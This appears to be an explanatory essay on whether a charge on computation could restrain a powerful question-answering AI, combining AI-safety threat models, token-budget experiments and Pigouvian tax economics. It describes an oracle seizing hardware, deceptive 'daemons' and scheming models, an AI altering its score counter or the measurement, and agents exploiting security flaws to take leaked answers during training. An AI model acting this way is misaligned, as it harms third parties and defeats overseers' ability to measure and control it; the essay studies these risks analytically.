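# Can charging for computation contain the side effects of a powerful question-answering AI?

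## What would the charge be, and what is it meant to prevent?

A computation charge is a price on the computing work an AI does to answer a question. The unit might be a single program step, a token (one of the word fragments that language models read and write) or an hour of a chip's time. In AI safety, the charge is a possible restraint on a powerful AI that only answers questions. Even such an AI could do damage while working out an answer, for example by taking over hardware that other people depend on, and people could do damage with the answer. The hope is that an AI or a customer facing the charge will use less computation, and that less computation will mean less damage.

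This proposal has no standard statement. Its parts are spread across forum posts, technical papers on AI safety and a much older economic literature on pollution. The closest precedent is *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong by a user called jacobt. Its design penalises the AI for each step it computes. The idea of taxing an activity according to the harm it does to others comes from economists, while machine-learning researchers have proposed the main alternative, a penalty on how much the AI changes the world.

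### Oracles

Writers on AI risk use the name "oracle" for an AI built only to answer questions, with no other way of acting on the world. LessWrong's user-written encyclopedia entry, *Oracle AI*, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligent AI that was free to act would need goals that fitted human interests in every situation it met, and nobody knows how to write those goals down. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) turned to oracles because the general problem had proved "considerably harder than expected". If an AI only answers questions, people still make the decisions, and the AI's own goals seem to matter much less.

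Some enthusiasts went further and supposed that an oracle would have no goals at all. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, the AI-safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) tried to show that this could not be true of any useful oracle. He gives the example of a person who hears someone ask the time and answers "7:30". To do this, the person had to want to answer, own a watch, and turn their head to look at it, a skill they learned as a crawling infant. The person doesn't notice these requirements, so answering seems effortless and doesn't feel like pursuing a goal.

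Hard questions require much more background work. Almost none of the outputs a computer could produce are correct answers, so a machine that reliably finds one must search in a very directed way. Yudkowsky calls this optimisation and measures its strength by how small a target the process can hit in a large space of possibilities. The search has a goal, answering the question, whatever the builders call it. That goal leads to others, such as choosing efficient methods, gathering information and improving the search program.

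The argument is convincing about search but less convincing about the outside world. A pocket calculator also hits small targets, but it doesn't take over outside resources, such as a power station, because nothing inside it represents them as something to use. LessWrong's entry leaves room for machines like this, though it would not call them AIs. Optimisation leads to danger only if we also assume that the oracle can affect things beyond its own program, has a model of them, and ranks its options by how good an answer they lead to. Yudkowsky claimed that building a safe oracle is a large technical problem, and that the word "just" in "just answer questions" hides it. He did not claim that building one was impossible.

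Under those extra assumptions, an oracle that ranks its options by the quality of the answer has a reason to acquire more hardware, because more computing power generally gives better answers. The same LessWrong entry describes an extreme case in which the oracle might turn all the matter outside its box into computronium, a hypothetical material arranged purely for computing, and kill everything alive in the process. An entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for researchers, states the conditions more carefully. Extra computing power has to improve the result, and gathering it must not use up matter, time or effort that the goal needs more. Pure mathematics fits these conditions best, because its only input is computation.

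### The Riemann hypothesis

That is why the stock example is mathematical. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The AI converts the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. The idea may go back to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, who imagined a machine taking over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the same purpose. Bostrom retold it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The AI in the story acts without malice, following instructions that assign value only to a proof.

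The Riemann hypothesis is no longer open. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved it together with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that a group of independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. The work went fast. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a timeline from Alpöge's letter that starts with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

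Alpöge has not disclosed how much computation the Riemann proof took, but the size of the output gives some idea. It includes 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files and an unpublished draft of more than 250,000 pages, according to *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog Grey Enlightenment. The blogger points out that no model can hold a draft of that length in its working context, so somebody must have split the job into thousands of pieces and probably ran many of them at the same time. The blogger had just spent $1,300 on subscriptions and extra usage for a smaller mathematical project, and guesses that the Riemann proof took at least 1,000 times as much computation. At the same prices, that would come to $1.3 million or more. The blogger has no inside knowledge, so this estimate deserves little weight.

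Whatever the true number, the proof came from computers that already existed. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, finds this reassuring. Claude worked on an enormously hard problem for weeks, and there were no reports of it breaking into anything to get help. An earlier attempt supports the same view. In August, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a staff member told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but instead of acquiring more hardware, as the machine in the thought experiment does, it returned a partial result. It raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

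This is evidence that an AI can be good enough to settle the question without grabbing resources to do it, which is a narrower point than Snider would like. It is little guide to how an AI would behave if its score depended entirely on the answer and it controlled its own supply of chips, since Alpöge and his employer presumably decided how many machines to run. The absence of news reports is also weak evidence that nothing untoward happened. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the proof as a warning, arguing that methods this strong should carry over to any task with a checkable result, including building better AI. Both readings can be true. The old story overstated how much hardware the problem needed, and machines that can solve such problems have arrived sooner than almost anyone forecast.

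### How far today's models are oracles

Much earlier, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had reviewed ways to control an oracle. They considered physical confinement, ways of checking its accuracy, the difficulty of programming an AI to do nothing except answer, and the psychological weaknesses it might exploit in the people who talk to it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, but "still remains potentially dangerous".

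An oracle is connected to the world through at least the questions it receives and the answers it gives, and a sufficiently capable one could have large effects through those alone. If an oracle is safe only when its goals completely match human values, its builders must solve the problem it was supposed to let them avoid. A computation charge is attractive partly because counting chip-hours doesn't require anyone to describe human values.

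Current models only sometimes fit the definition of an oracle. A chatbot that answers questions in text and has no tools comes close, leaving aside whether it is superintelligent. The same model with access to files, a code compiler and the internet is an agent, meaning a system that takes actions in pursuit of a task. Snider describes Claude's development as a move from the chatroom to something users can leave running unsupervised on their computers for weeks. Whether a model is an oracle or an agent now depends mostly on what the operator connects it to. Even answering a purely mathematical question, the Riemann hypothesis, took agent-like work, because producing a proof that Lean accepts means writing files, compiling them, reading the errors and trying again many times.

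In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues observed that systems that only output recommendations have relatively little potential to cause harm, whereas systems with direct control can cause harm that people may be unable to correct or oversee. They also saw a general trend towards more autonomy. A restraint that works only for pure oracles would therefore miss much of what people now use AI for, including a good deal of question-answering.

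### Side effects and externalities

The same paper is the usual starting point for discussions of side effects. A side effect is a change an AI causes in the world that is not part of its task. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot whose reward depends only on moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward and going around takes longer. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets and walls, and no list of such penalties is ever complete. The damage to the Earth in the Riemann story is the same kind of side effect.

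In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision, and that the person deciding neither pays for nor receives. Smoke from a factory is the textbook case. Amodei and colleagues write that avoiding side effects is "a proxy for the thing we really care about", which is avoiding negative externalities, since a side effect that everyone likes doesn't need to be prevented.

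An oracle could also cause externalities that harm third parties without having any side effects. Suppose someone asks how to make a poison, gets a correct recipe and uses it. The recipe was the task, so it isn't a side effect by the definition above, but the harm to the victim is a severe externality.

A charge on computation treats computation as a proxy for side effects, which are already a proxy for harm to others. Either proxy can fail, and the risk grows when a system is optimising hard against the measure. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose success normally correlates with how much bleach it uses. If the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. A charge would reward the AI for using less of something rather than more, but it relies on the same kind of correlation.

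### Three ways to limit computation

The charge is finite and applies to something countable because an AI could not obey a total ban on side effects. Yudkowsky encountered a proposal for such a ban, which would give the AI infinite negative utility (an infinitely bad score) if it affected the world in any way except through its answers. But thinking moves electrons through transistors, and a spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the room, which chaotic physics can magnify over time. Every available action would therefore score minus infinity, so the rule would not favour any of them. A finite charge can still favour some actions over others, since it penalises them according to how much they use of whatever is counted.

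The charge has three versions, which affect different parties. Let V be the value that the AI's makers place on an answer and c the number of units of computation used to produce it.

An internal charge is part of the AI's own objective, and no money changes hands. The AI tries to maximise V − λc, where V is the value of its answer, c is the amount of computation it uses, and λ is the charge per unit. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 100 points, and that the AI expects to be right 90% of the time after 1,000 chip-hours and 99% of the time after a million. With no charge, it has reason to use the other 999,000 chip-hours to gain nine expected points. At a thousandth of a point per chip-hour, the charge for them would be 999 points, so it stops at 1,000. At a millionth of a point, the charge would be about one point, so it goes on to the million. The result depends on the rate, which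 the formula does not specify. Economists' answer is a Pigouvian tax, which sets the rate equal to the harm that one more unit does to other people.

A user charge is a sum of money billed to whoever asks the question or runs the AI. It leaves the AI's objective at V and influences people's decisions about whether to ask and how much computation to allow. A person with a casual question will economise, but a company that expects to make a fortune from those last nine points will pay. Commercial AI prices already look something like this, as the blogger's $1,300 bill suggests, although sellers set them to earn revenue and have no particular reason to match them to harm.

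A hard budget is a fixed limit B on computation, at which the operator stops the AI. The AI maximises V as long as c stays below B. With a limit of 10,000 chip-hours, the AI in the example can't reach the million chip-hours, however much the answer is worth. But computation below the limit carries no charge, so the AI has no reason to stop at 1,000 chip-hours if continuing improves its chances even slightly.

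All three versions need a meter to count the computation. This is straightforward on a company's own servers but much harder on hardware that an AI has taken without permission, as in the Riemann story.

### Two routes to harm

A charge might prevent harm of two quite different kinds, and much of the confusion around oracles comes from running them together.

One kind of side effect comes from the resources the AI takes to find the answer. The extreme case is converting the solar system into computers, but taking electricity and chips that other people needed would count as well. A charge for computation applies directly to this kind of harm, because the harm comes from using what is being charged for. But an oracle could also use other resources, such as information. Snider mentions that Claude might have hacked into Harvard's mathematics department to look for somebody else's proof. Such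 a theft would save computation, so an internal charge would make it more attractive.

The other kind of harm comes from someone believing the answer and acting on it. One reader of *Dreams of Friendliness* imagined a user asking "How can I Take Over The World?" and receiving a plan that worked. Harm is also possible when the user has no bad intentions. Yudkowsky worried that an oracle might not consider the consequences of its answers, or might weigh those consequences differently from the people who asked, and so fail to warn them that they were about to lose something they value.

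People may also act on answers that they do not fully understand. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes Alpöge as presenting his complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". This is tolerable for a theorem, because a program can confirm that the theorem is true and little goes wrong while mathematicians work to understand it. There is no such program for checking an economic policy or a new microbe. A computation charge would reduce this kind of harm only if dangerous answers generally took more computation than safe ones, or if the charge deterred people from asking for them.

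## What does an AI do when each step of computation costs it something?

### A penalty on every step

The 2012 forum post *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* describes an internal penalty for computation and includes computer code. Its author, jacobt, wanted an AI for problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as finding a proof or predicting how a protein folds. Each problem comes with a penalty rate for computation and a scoring function that gives any proposed answer a mark from 0 to 1. In the post's example, the task is to choose numbers from 4, 5, −3, −5, −6 and 9 that add up to zero. Choosing 4, 5, −3 and −6 earns a mark of 1, a wrong choice earns 0, and the penalty rate is 0.000001 per step.

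A program called the optimizer works on the problem inside an interpreter, which runs the optimizer's code one step at a time and counts the steps. When the optimizer returns an answer, the system takes the answer's mark and subtracts the penalty rate times the number of steps. A correct answer after 200,000 steps scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The interpreter also enforces a hard limit of 1 divided by the penalty rate, which here is a million steps. If no answer has arrived by then, it stops the run and the score is zero. At that point the penalty equals the highest possible mark, so further work could not raise the score above zero.

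The code also raises any negative score to zero. A wrong answer therefore scores zero whether it took ten steps or 900,000, and the penalty for computation lowers the score only when the answer is correct. An optimizer that can check its own attempts, and hasn't yet found a correct one, loses no points by continuing to the limit. The penalty still favors quick methods, but only the hard budget stops an unsuccessful search.

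jacobt meant the optimizer to improve itself by working on its own code. The system scores each candidate replacement by its average performance on a fixed set of training problems, with a deduction for long code to discourage it from simply memorising the answers. The optimizer has a million steps to find a better version. If it fails, the system halves the penalty rate, which doubles the limit, and tries again. After ten failures in a row the limit is about a billion steps, and after twenty it is about a trillion. A success resets the rate, but the loop runs forever, so nothing limits the total. When a problem is so hard that progress stalls, as in the Riemann story, the charge falls towards zero.

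jacobt included the penalty to make the optimizer efficient, and based the case for safety on how the system accepts new versions. A new version must score better immediately, so the system never rewards a plan that lowers the score now to gain resources later. jacobt also wanted to disconnect the machine from the internet during each run, and thought the greatest danger was that criminals would use a good optimizer to design weapons.

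One commenter asked what would happen if the first optimizer were a crude simulation of a human brain that wanted to take over the world and knew how the tests worked. Presumably it would do well on the tests to survive. jacobt replied that nobody should start from a program with drives about the outside world. The commenter also pointed out that the owner of a safe optimizer could ask it to model the real world and then find a plan for achieving some goal there. Charging for each step does not address either problem.

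### The stopping point

How much computation does a given charge allow? Suppose that the chance of having the right answer after n steps is 1 − exp(−n/100,000), so that every further 100,000 steps removes about 63% of the remaining chance of failure. Suppose too that the AI can't tell whether its current answer is right, and must decide in advance how long to run. If a right answer is worth 1 and each step costs 0.000001, its expected score is

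1 − exp(−n/100,000) − 0.000001n.

Another step is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of success by more than 0.000001. The gain from one more step is exp(−n/100,000)/100,000. This falls to 0.000001 when exp(−n/100,000) = 0.1, which means that n = 100,000 × ln 10, or about 230,000 steps. At that point the AI has a 90% chance of being right and pays a penalty of 0.23, for an expected score of 0.67. (This ignores jacobt's rule that scores can't be negative. With that rule, the best stopping point is about 218,000 steps.)

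If a right answer is instead worth 1,000 and the charge stays the same, the AI continues until exp(−n/100,000) = 0.0001, which takes about 921,000 steps, 690,000 more than before. In general, if V is the value of a right answer, λ the charge per step and s the 100,000 in the formula, the AI stops after s × ln(V/λs) steps. V and λ appear only as a ratio, so how much a given charge limits computation depends on the value of a right answer. Making the answer a thousand times more valuable has the same effect as cutting the charge to a thousandth of its size.

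Raising the stakes a thousandfold leads to only four times as much computation because the returns to extra work fall off quickly on this curve. If the chance of success were instead n/(n + 100,000), which approaches certainty much more slowly, the same change in stakes would move the stopping point from about 216,000 steps to 9.9 million. Some problems might need a billion steps before there was any chance of success. An AI would not attempt one for a reward of 1, but it would break even at a reward of 1,000 and attempt it for anything more.

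The maximum mark of 1 contains the AI in jacobt's design. With that maximum and a charge of 0.000001 per step, any plan that uses more than a million steps ends with a net score below zero, whatever the curve looks like. If the mark had no upper limit, for example because it measured the money an answer made, the charge would not guarantee any limit on steps. A hard budget would still limit the AI to a million steps. Economists have long compared fixing a price with fixing a quantity, mostly for pollution.

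DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used almost the same calculation to train a commercial language model. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company deducted a charge from the model's reward for every token of reasoning. The charge fell exponentially as an effort setting rose from 1 to 100. DeepSeek justified this by assuming that the model maximises its chance of solving the problem minus the total charge for its tokens, and that the benefit of extra tokens decays exponentially. Under these assumptions, the optimal length of reasoning rises linearly with the effort setting, for the same reason that multiplying the stakes by 1,000 added a fixed number of steps above.

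The charge clearly changed the model's behaviour. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 made responses between 2.0 and 3.1 times as long on all eight reasoning tests that DeepSeek reports. On one set of very hard mathematics problems, the average response grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100, and accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. But DeepSeek capped the total deduction for any one response, so once a response reaches the cap, further tokens add nothing to it. This is sensible for saving money on ordinary questions, but it is backwards for containment, because the longest runs are the most worrying.

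### Games in which players pay to think

Charging an AI for computation can change which answer it gives, as well as how long it works. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) model games in which each player chooses a computer program instead of a move. The payoff depends on what the programs do and on the resources they use, such as running time or memory. Other theorists cap how much a player can compute but don't charge for it, as Halpern, Pass and Seeman explain in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013). These two approaches correspond to an internal charge and a hard budget.

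Halpern and Pass begin with a player who sees a large odd number and is asked whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. Ordinary game theory treats computation as free, so the player's best choice is to work out the answer however long the number is. If computation costs money, working out the answer for a long enough number costs more than the extra dollar it would earn, so the best choice is to decline. An oracle charged for computation should likewise say when a question is too expensive to answer.

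The good result depends on the $1,000 fine for mistakes. Without it, a player could say "not prime" every time without looking at the number and earn about $1.94 on average, because about 97% of the odd numbers between 2<sup>100</sup> and 2<sup>101</sup> are not prime. Charging for computation makes guessing more attractive, so the scoring has to punish wrong answers or reward honest refusals.

Some other effects are harder to foresee. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose at random. Halpern and Pass show that if players are charged more for choosing at random than for making a fixed choice, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that for every pair of strategies, at least one player would gain by switching. A player who randomises would gain by switching to the best fixed choice, which carries a smaller charge, and an opponent can always beat a fixed choice.

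Charging for memory can have a better result by encouraging cooperation. When two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, standard theory predicts that they will betray each other from the start. But to betray the other at the best moment, a player has to keep track of the rounds. If the charge for memory is high enough and the game is long, both players do better using "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

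Halpern and Pass applied the same framework to individual decisions in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011). They found that costly computation can account for some human biases, such as giving too much weight to early evidence and sticking with what one already has. By the same logic, an oracle penalized for further computation might keep its first adequate answer even after better evidence arrives.

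The theory assumes that players know what every program would cost to run, and it doesn't charge them for working out which program is best. Real AI systems are far from this. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five language models doing tasks such as fixing software and managing a simulated warehouse. They then showed each model its own partial progress and asked how much more it would need to spend, or whether success had become impossible.

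In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On runs that failed, they usually recognised the problem only in the last fifth of the run. Stopping a run as soon as the model called it impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The five models included GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken. Still, a charge can't make an AI abandon hopeless work if it believes the work is about to succeed.

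### Language models under token budgets

Developers penalize models for using tokens mainly to save money, but a crude penalty can ruin a model. *HMPO* (2026), which presents a method for shortening models' reasoning, warns that a simple length penalty can teach a model to give short, wrong answers, because brevity alone earns reward. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), two training runs with explicit length penalties taught the model to write as little as possible, and its accuracy fell to zero. A run with a fixed token budget and no penalty for tokens within it kept improving.

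DeepSeek trained a capable model with a penalty, so *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* goes too far in concluding that hard limits are fundamentally better than penalties. The design of the penalty seems to matter more. *HMPO* avoids rewarding quick wrong answers by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct. jacobt's rule against negative scores has much the same effect, since a quick wrong answer scores no higher than a slow one.

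Another method, used in *LACONIC* (2026), adjusts the charge during training to keep the average response near a chosen length, so there is no need to guess the right charge. With targets between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, a small mathematical model quickly came under its target and stayed close to it. But the method controls only the average, so it would allow an occasional enormous run as long as the other answers were short.

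Shorter reasoning can also be worse. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports that a budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of a model's reasoning, with an accuracy of 52.9% on a test of decision-making, compared with 61.7% with no length penalty. But without the penalty, about a third of the responses had still not finished after 4,096 tokens, while with a budget of 3,072 tokens only about a tenth failed to finish. A moderate charge may therefore help a model reach a conclusion at all.

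Telling a model its budget in the prompt doesn't seem to work, though it would be much easier. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) had a model try to repair each of 136 small programs four times under each of several conditions. With no budget beyond a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, it fixed the program in 73.5% of runs. When the researchers imposed a limit of 1,532 tokens without telling the model, enough for about two attempts, it succeeded in 53.5%. The tokens used per successful repair fell from 13,720 to 1,179.

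Telling the model about the limit raised its success rate to 57.9%, but a placebo, an irrelevant sentence about the task being one item in a batch, raised it to 60.7%. Counting down the remaining tokens at every turn did not help either. These were small repairs by open models, and stronger models may make better use of the information. But a sentence about a budget is not an internal charge, because it gives the model no reason to value the tokens it saves.

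Even models with adjustable effort don't seem to weigh whether further computation is worthwhile in the way the stopping calculation assumes. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that the effort setting acts like "a fixed multiplier on computation". At high effort, agents used far more tokens on tasks that they could already solve at low effort. An AI that was charged for every step and recognised that it had the answer would stop there.

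These experiments show that charges and limits can reduce computation, but they measured tokens and accuracy rather than side effects, so they don't show a reduction in harm. Discouragingly, DeepSeek reports that during training it often saw agents trying to cheat, including by exploiting security flaws and taking leaked answers from servers that distribute software. DeepSeek doesn't blame the token charge for this, but a charge can encourage thefts like taking leaked answers.

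### Do cheap programs have room for hidden goals?

Another reason to want AI systems to compute as little as possible is that training might produce a program that has goals of its own and gives good answers only because training discards programs that give bad ones. When circumstances change, it might instead give answers that serve its own goals. Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, calls such a program a daemon. In *Open question* (2018), he asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could ever be one. A circuit here is a network of simple logic gates, and its size roughly measures how much computation it does.

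Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task would not contain a daemon. A daemon has to work out whether to answer well, and as long as it is behaving well, it always concludes that it should. A smaller circuit could skip this reasoning and just answer. If that is right, a strong enough preference for programs that use less computation would eliminate daemons. But Christiano could not prove it. He had no precise definition of a daemon, and its scheming might be so entangled with its useful work that no efficient procedure could separate the two.

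Evan Hubinger, who worked on the question at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, argued the other way in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). Suppose a program has to handle many different tasks, such as learning to classify images from whatever examples it receives. The approach that takes the least computation may be to run a learning process that finds a suitable model for each task and then uses it. The learning process would itself take little computation, but it need not look for models that do, and it might select a deceptive one. The outer program would then be the smallest possible and have no hidden goals, but its answers could still be deceptive.

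A commenter objected that the program using the least computation wouldn't need to learn anything, because it could have the right answers built in. Hubinger replied that a table of answers grows with the number of tasks while a learning process stays the same size, so with enough tasks learning takes less computation. Another commenter noticed that the formal proof would work equally well for any trait, not just deception. The proof shows that if the program using the least computation for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, there is a single larger task for which the program using the least computation is also deceptive. Whether such a set exists is a matter of judgement, and Hubinger's argument about learning makes it plausible but doesn't establish it. He concluded that penalising computation can't be the whole solution, but might be part of one. It would help if the penalty also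 applied to whatever the program learns internally, but nobody knew how to ensure that.

Another difficulty is that a penalty on computation may have little effect on scheming, in which an AI fakes good behaviour during training. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a report on this possibility, tried to estimate how much computation scheming would use. If a model can perform up to 10,000 sequential steps of reasoning for each input, and deciding to play along with its training takes ten of them, scheming would use about 0.1% of its computation. In the worked example above, that is 230 of the 230,000 steps, and the AI would lose 0.00023 of a point for them.

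Carlsmith thinks that the extra computation scheming requires probably outweighs any advantage schemers get from being able to use simpler goals, but that both effects could easily be small compared with the noise. The noise can be large. Nabi and colleagues cite a finding that the same coding task can take thirty times as many tokens on one run as on another. Scheming would require more computation if the AI also had to watch for chances to escape, avoid traps and keep its lies consistent. A charge on computation would therefore be more useful against a schemer that people were already monitoring closely.

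### Tiny questions

A charge on each answer also doesn't limit the number of answers. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky mentioned that a badly designed oracle might fill the universe with "tiny users asking tiny questions" and give them fast answers that take little computation. Suppose every right answer earns a point and every step deducts a millionth of a point. The hard question in the worked example has an expected score of 0.67. Ten thousand trivial questions, at ten steps each, would earn 10,000 points and lose a tenth of a point to the charge. An AI maximizing its total score would gain more by arranging for more trivial questions than by working on hard ones, and the charge would make hard ones even less attractive. Building the users might also take vast amounts of matter, which a charge on computation wouldn't cover.

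An AI can gain by attracting extra questions only if its points add up across questions and it can influence who asks them. jacobt's design scores the optimizer by its average on a fixed list of problems, so extra questions would not raise its score. A commercial system trained to maximize the total number of satisfied users would be more likely to have this problem. The solution is to limit the total reward or the number of answers, because any positive reward for an extra answer can outweigh a small enough computation penalty.

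### Limits on time, money and output

When someone proposes a limit like this, a critic usually describes how a superintelligence could obey it and still kill everyone. The proposer adds another restriction, and the critic finds another loophole. Supporters of limits reply that the restrictions are still useful, because each loophole may be harder to exploit than the one before, and the first very capable AIs will not be able to do everything.

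Suppose an oracle has one day, $5,000 worth of computing and ten pages of output in which to design a bridge, and its score can't exceed 1. Taking over the world would probably require more time, computing and output than that. The AI also couldn't spend years quietly gathering strength, because nothing that happens after the first day counts towards its score.

A bounded score and a charge for computation are more useful together than apart. With only a bounded score, as with only a hard budget, the AI still has a reason to use more computation for tiny gains in certainty. Even a small charge can remove that reason, and the bounded score keeps high stakes from outweighing the charge.

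The most serious objection is that strict limits make an AI less useful. An AI that considers only the next minute can't plan a project that takes years, and some large tasks don't divide into small ones. Developers who accept strict limits may lose business to competitors who don't. Carlsmith makes the related point that some ways of restricting models' computation to discourage scheming come close to using less capable models. Supporters answer that developers also want to avoid accidents, lawsuits and regulation, and that even generous limits rule out the most extreme plans. For example, a company that will never need a trillion paperclips loses nothing by setting its AI's maximum there. This answer is persuasive for ordinary commercial work, but much less so for the ambitious research that would make a powerful oracle worth building.

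An AI might also tamper with the measurement. A time limit relies on a clock and a computation charge on a counter. If the AI's score depends on the counter's reading, the AI can improve its score by changing the reading instead of saving computation. jacobt worried about a similar problem, an optimizer that learned to alter the variable holding the system's score, and wanted to keep the machine disconnected from the internet partly for that reason. A hard budget is safer if people enforce it from outside, for example by cutting the power, because the limit then doesn't depend on what the AI is trying to maximise.

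## When does a tax correct the harm that an activity does to others?

Economists studied how to set a charge on pollution long before anyone worried about how to set λ, the internal charge per unit of computation. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Arthur Pigou observed that industrialists care about the private product of their operations, not the social product. A business expands until one more unit of resources brings its owner no more than the unit costs. This is the best stopping point for society only if nobody else gains or loses.

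A Pigouvian tax makes whoever carries out an activity pay for the harm it does to others. In an example from Masur and Posner's *Toward a Pigouvian State* (2015), each unit of pollution does $100 of harm to people who live nearby, so the manufacturer pays a tax of $100 per unit. The manufacturer then pollutes only when the activity that causes the pollution is worth more than the harm.

### Where the decider stops

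Suppose a company uses c chip-hours to answer a question. The answer is worth b(c) to the company, the chips cost it k(c), and the work does h(c) of harm to other people. The company maximises b(c) − k(c), so it stops where b′(c) = k′(c), when the last chip-hour brings in exactly what it costs. The best choice for everyone together maximises b(c) − k(c) − h(c), which means stopping where b′(c) = k′(c) + h′(c). With a tax of t per chip-hour, the company stops where b′(c) = k′(c) + t. It therefore stops at the best level of c if t equals h′(c), the harm done by one more chip-hour, at that level.

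For example, suppose the first chip-hour is worth $10 to the company and each further one is worth a cent less than the one before, while every chip-hour costs the company $2 and does $3 of harm to others. Without a tax, the company uses 800 chip-hours. With a tax of $3 per chip-hour, it stops at 500. The 300 chip-hours it gives up would have earned it $450 in profit and done $900 of harm, so society is $450 better off. The company also pays $1,500 in tax, but this is a transfer that doesn't change society's total.

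The company still does $1,500 of harm after paying the tax. Pigou's rule is meant to prevent only harm that outweighs the benefit of the activity causing it, so even the right tax rate would not eliminate an oracle's side effects.

For an internal charge, λ has to express harm in the same units as the AI's score. If a right answer scores 100 points and is really worth $1 million, a point stands for $10,000, so a chip-hour that does $3 of harm should carry a charge of 0.0003 points. An AI uses more computation when V is larger, which is correct under Pigou's rule because a more valuable answer justifies more harm. But V has to reflect the answer's real value, and if the designers overstate it, the charge will be too weak. Economists usually assume that what customers will pay for something measures its real benefit to them, but there is no similar reason to assume that a number a programmer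 chose for a scoring function measures the real value of an answer.

### What the tax setter has to know

Masur and Posner argue that a regulator needs to know only the harm an activity does to tax it correctly, but must also know its benefits to regulate it by issuing orders. In the example above, a regulator who knew nothing about the company's business could set the tax at $3, but would need to know how much the company gains from each chip-hour to choose a hard budget of 500 chip-hours.

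A single tax rate is harder to set when the harm per unit changes with the amount of the activity. In *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, Baumol and Oates (1971) describe a factory that does 50 cents of damage with each unit of output but would do only 20 cents with the right smoke controls. The correct tax is 20 cents per unit, and a tax of 50 cents would make the factory cut back too far. The tax setter therefore has to estimate what the damage would be after the right changes have been made, and identifying those changes requires information about benefits as well as harm. Baumol and Oates warn that resetting the tax each time the damage changes need not lead to the right rate.

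They proposed a more modest approach. The government picks a somewhat arbitrary standard, such as a minimum level of oxygen in a river, and raises the tax until the river meets it. Nobody has to put a money value on the damage. A uniform tax also keeps the total cost of the cuts low, because each polluter cuts back until a further cut would cost more than the tax. In one case they cite, uniform taxes would have achieved a given level of water quality for about half the cost of direct controls. But they wanted governments to use such standards sparingly, where the harm was clearly large and feasible cuts would clearly reduce it. Baumol continued to work on how to set the rate in *On Taxation and the Control of Externalities* (1972).

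An official could use the same method for AI by choosing a target for total computation and raising a user charge until customers met it. However, computation is a less direct measure of what people care about than oxygen in a river is. A target for harmful incidents would be more direct, if incidents were common enough to count and small enough to learn from.

The right rate also depends on other policies and can depend on the distribution of income. Masur and Posner acknowledge that a gasoline tax may be inefficient if the government already regulates cars enough, and a computation charge could overcorrect if AI companies already refuse most dangerous questions. *Do Distributional Concerns Justify* (2025) finds that the best carbon tax exceeds the damage from carbon if richer households would choose more carbon-intensive goods than poorer households at the same income, and falls below it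 if poorer households would. In some cases the best policy is a subsidy. Income distribution matters in this way for a user charge but not for an internal charge, which takes no money from anyone.

Pigou doubted that governments would apply the theory well. Conversable Economist's *Pigouvian Taxes and Bounties* (2017) points out that politicians choose these taxes, and that Pigou distinguished the theoretical case for intervening from what public authorities would do in practice. Masur and Posner could not find any Pigouvian tax that the US Environmental Protection Agency had ever ordered.

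### Uncertain, late and enormous harms

Often nobody can tell in advance whether a particular act will do harm. The standard solution is to tax the expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. In *The Pigouvian Constitution*, Salib (2021) applies this to guns. Officials can't predict which household will have an accidental shooting, but they can estimate the average cost per gun-owning household, which Salib roughly puts at $1,000 a year. Each of these households would pay that amount and decide whether a gun was still worth owning.

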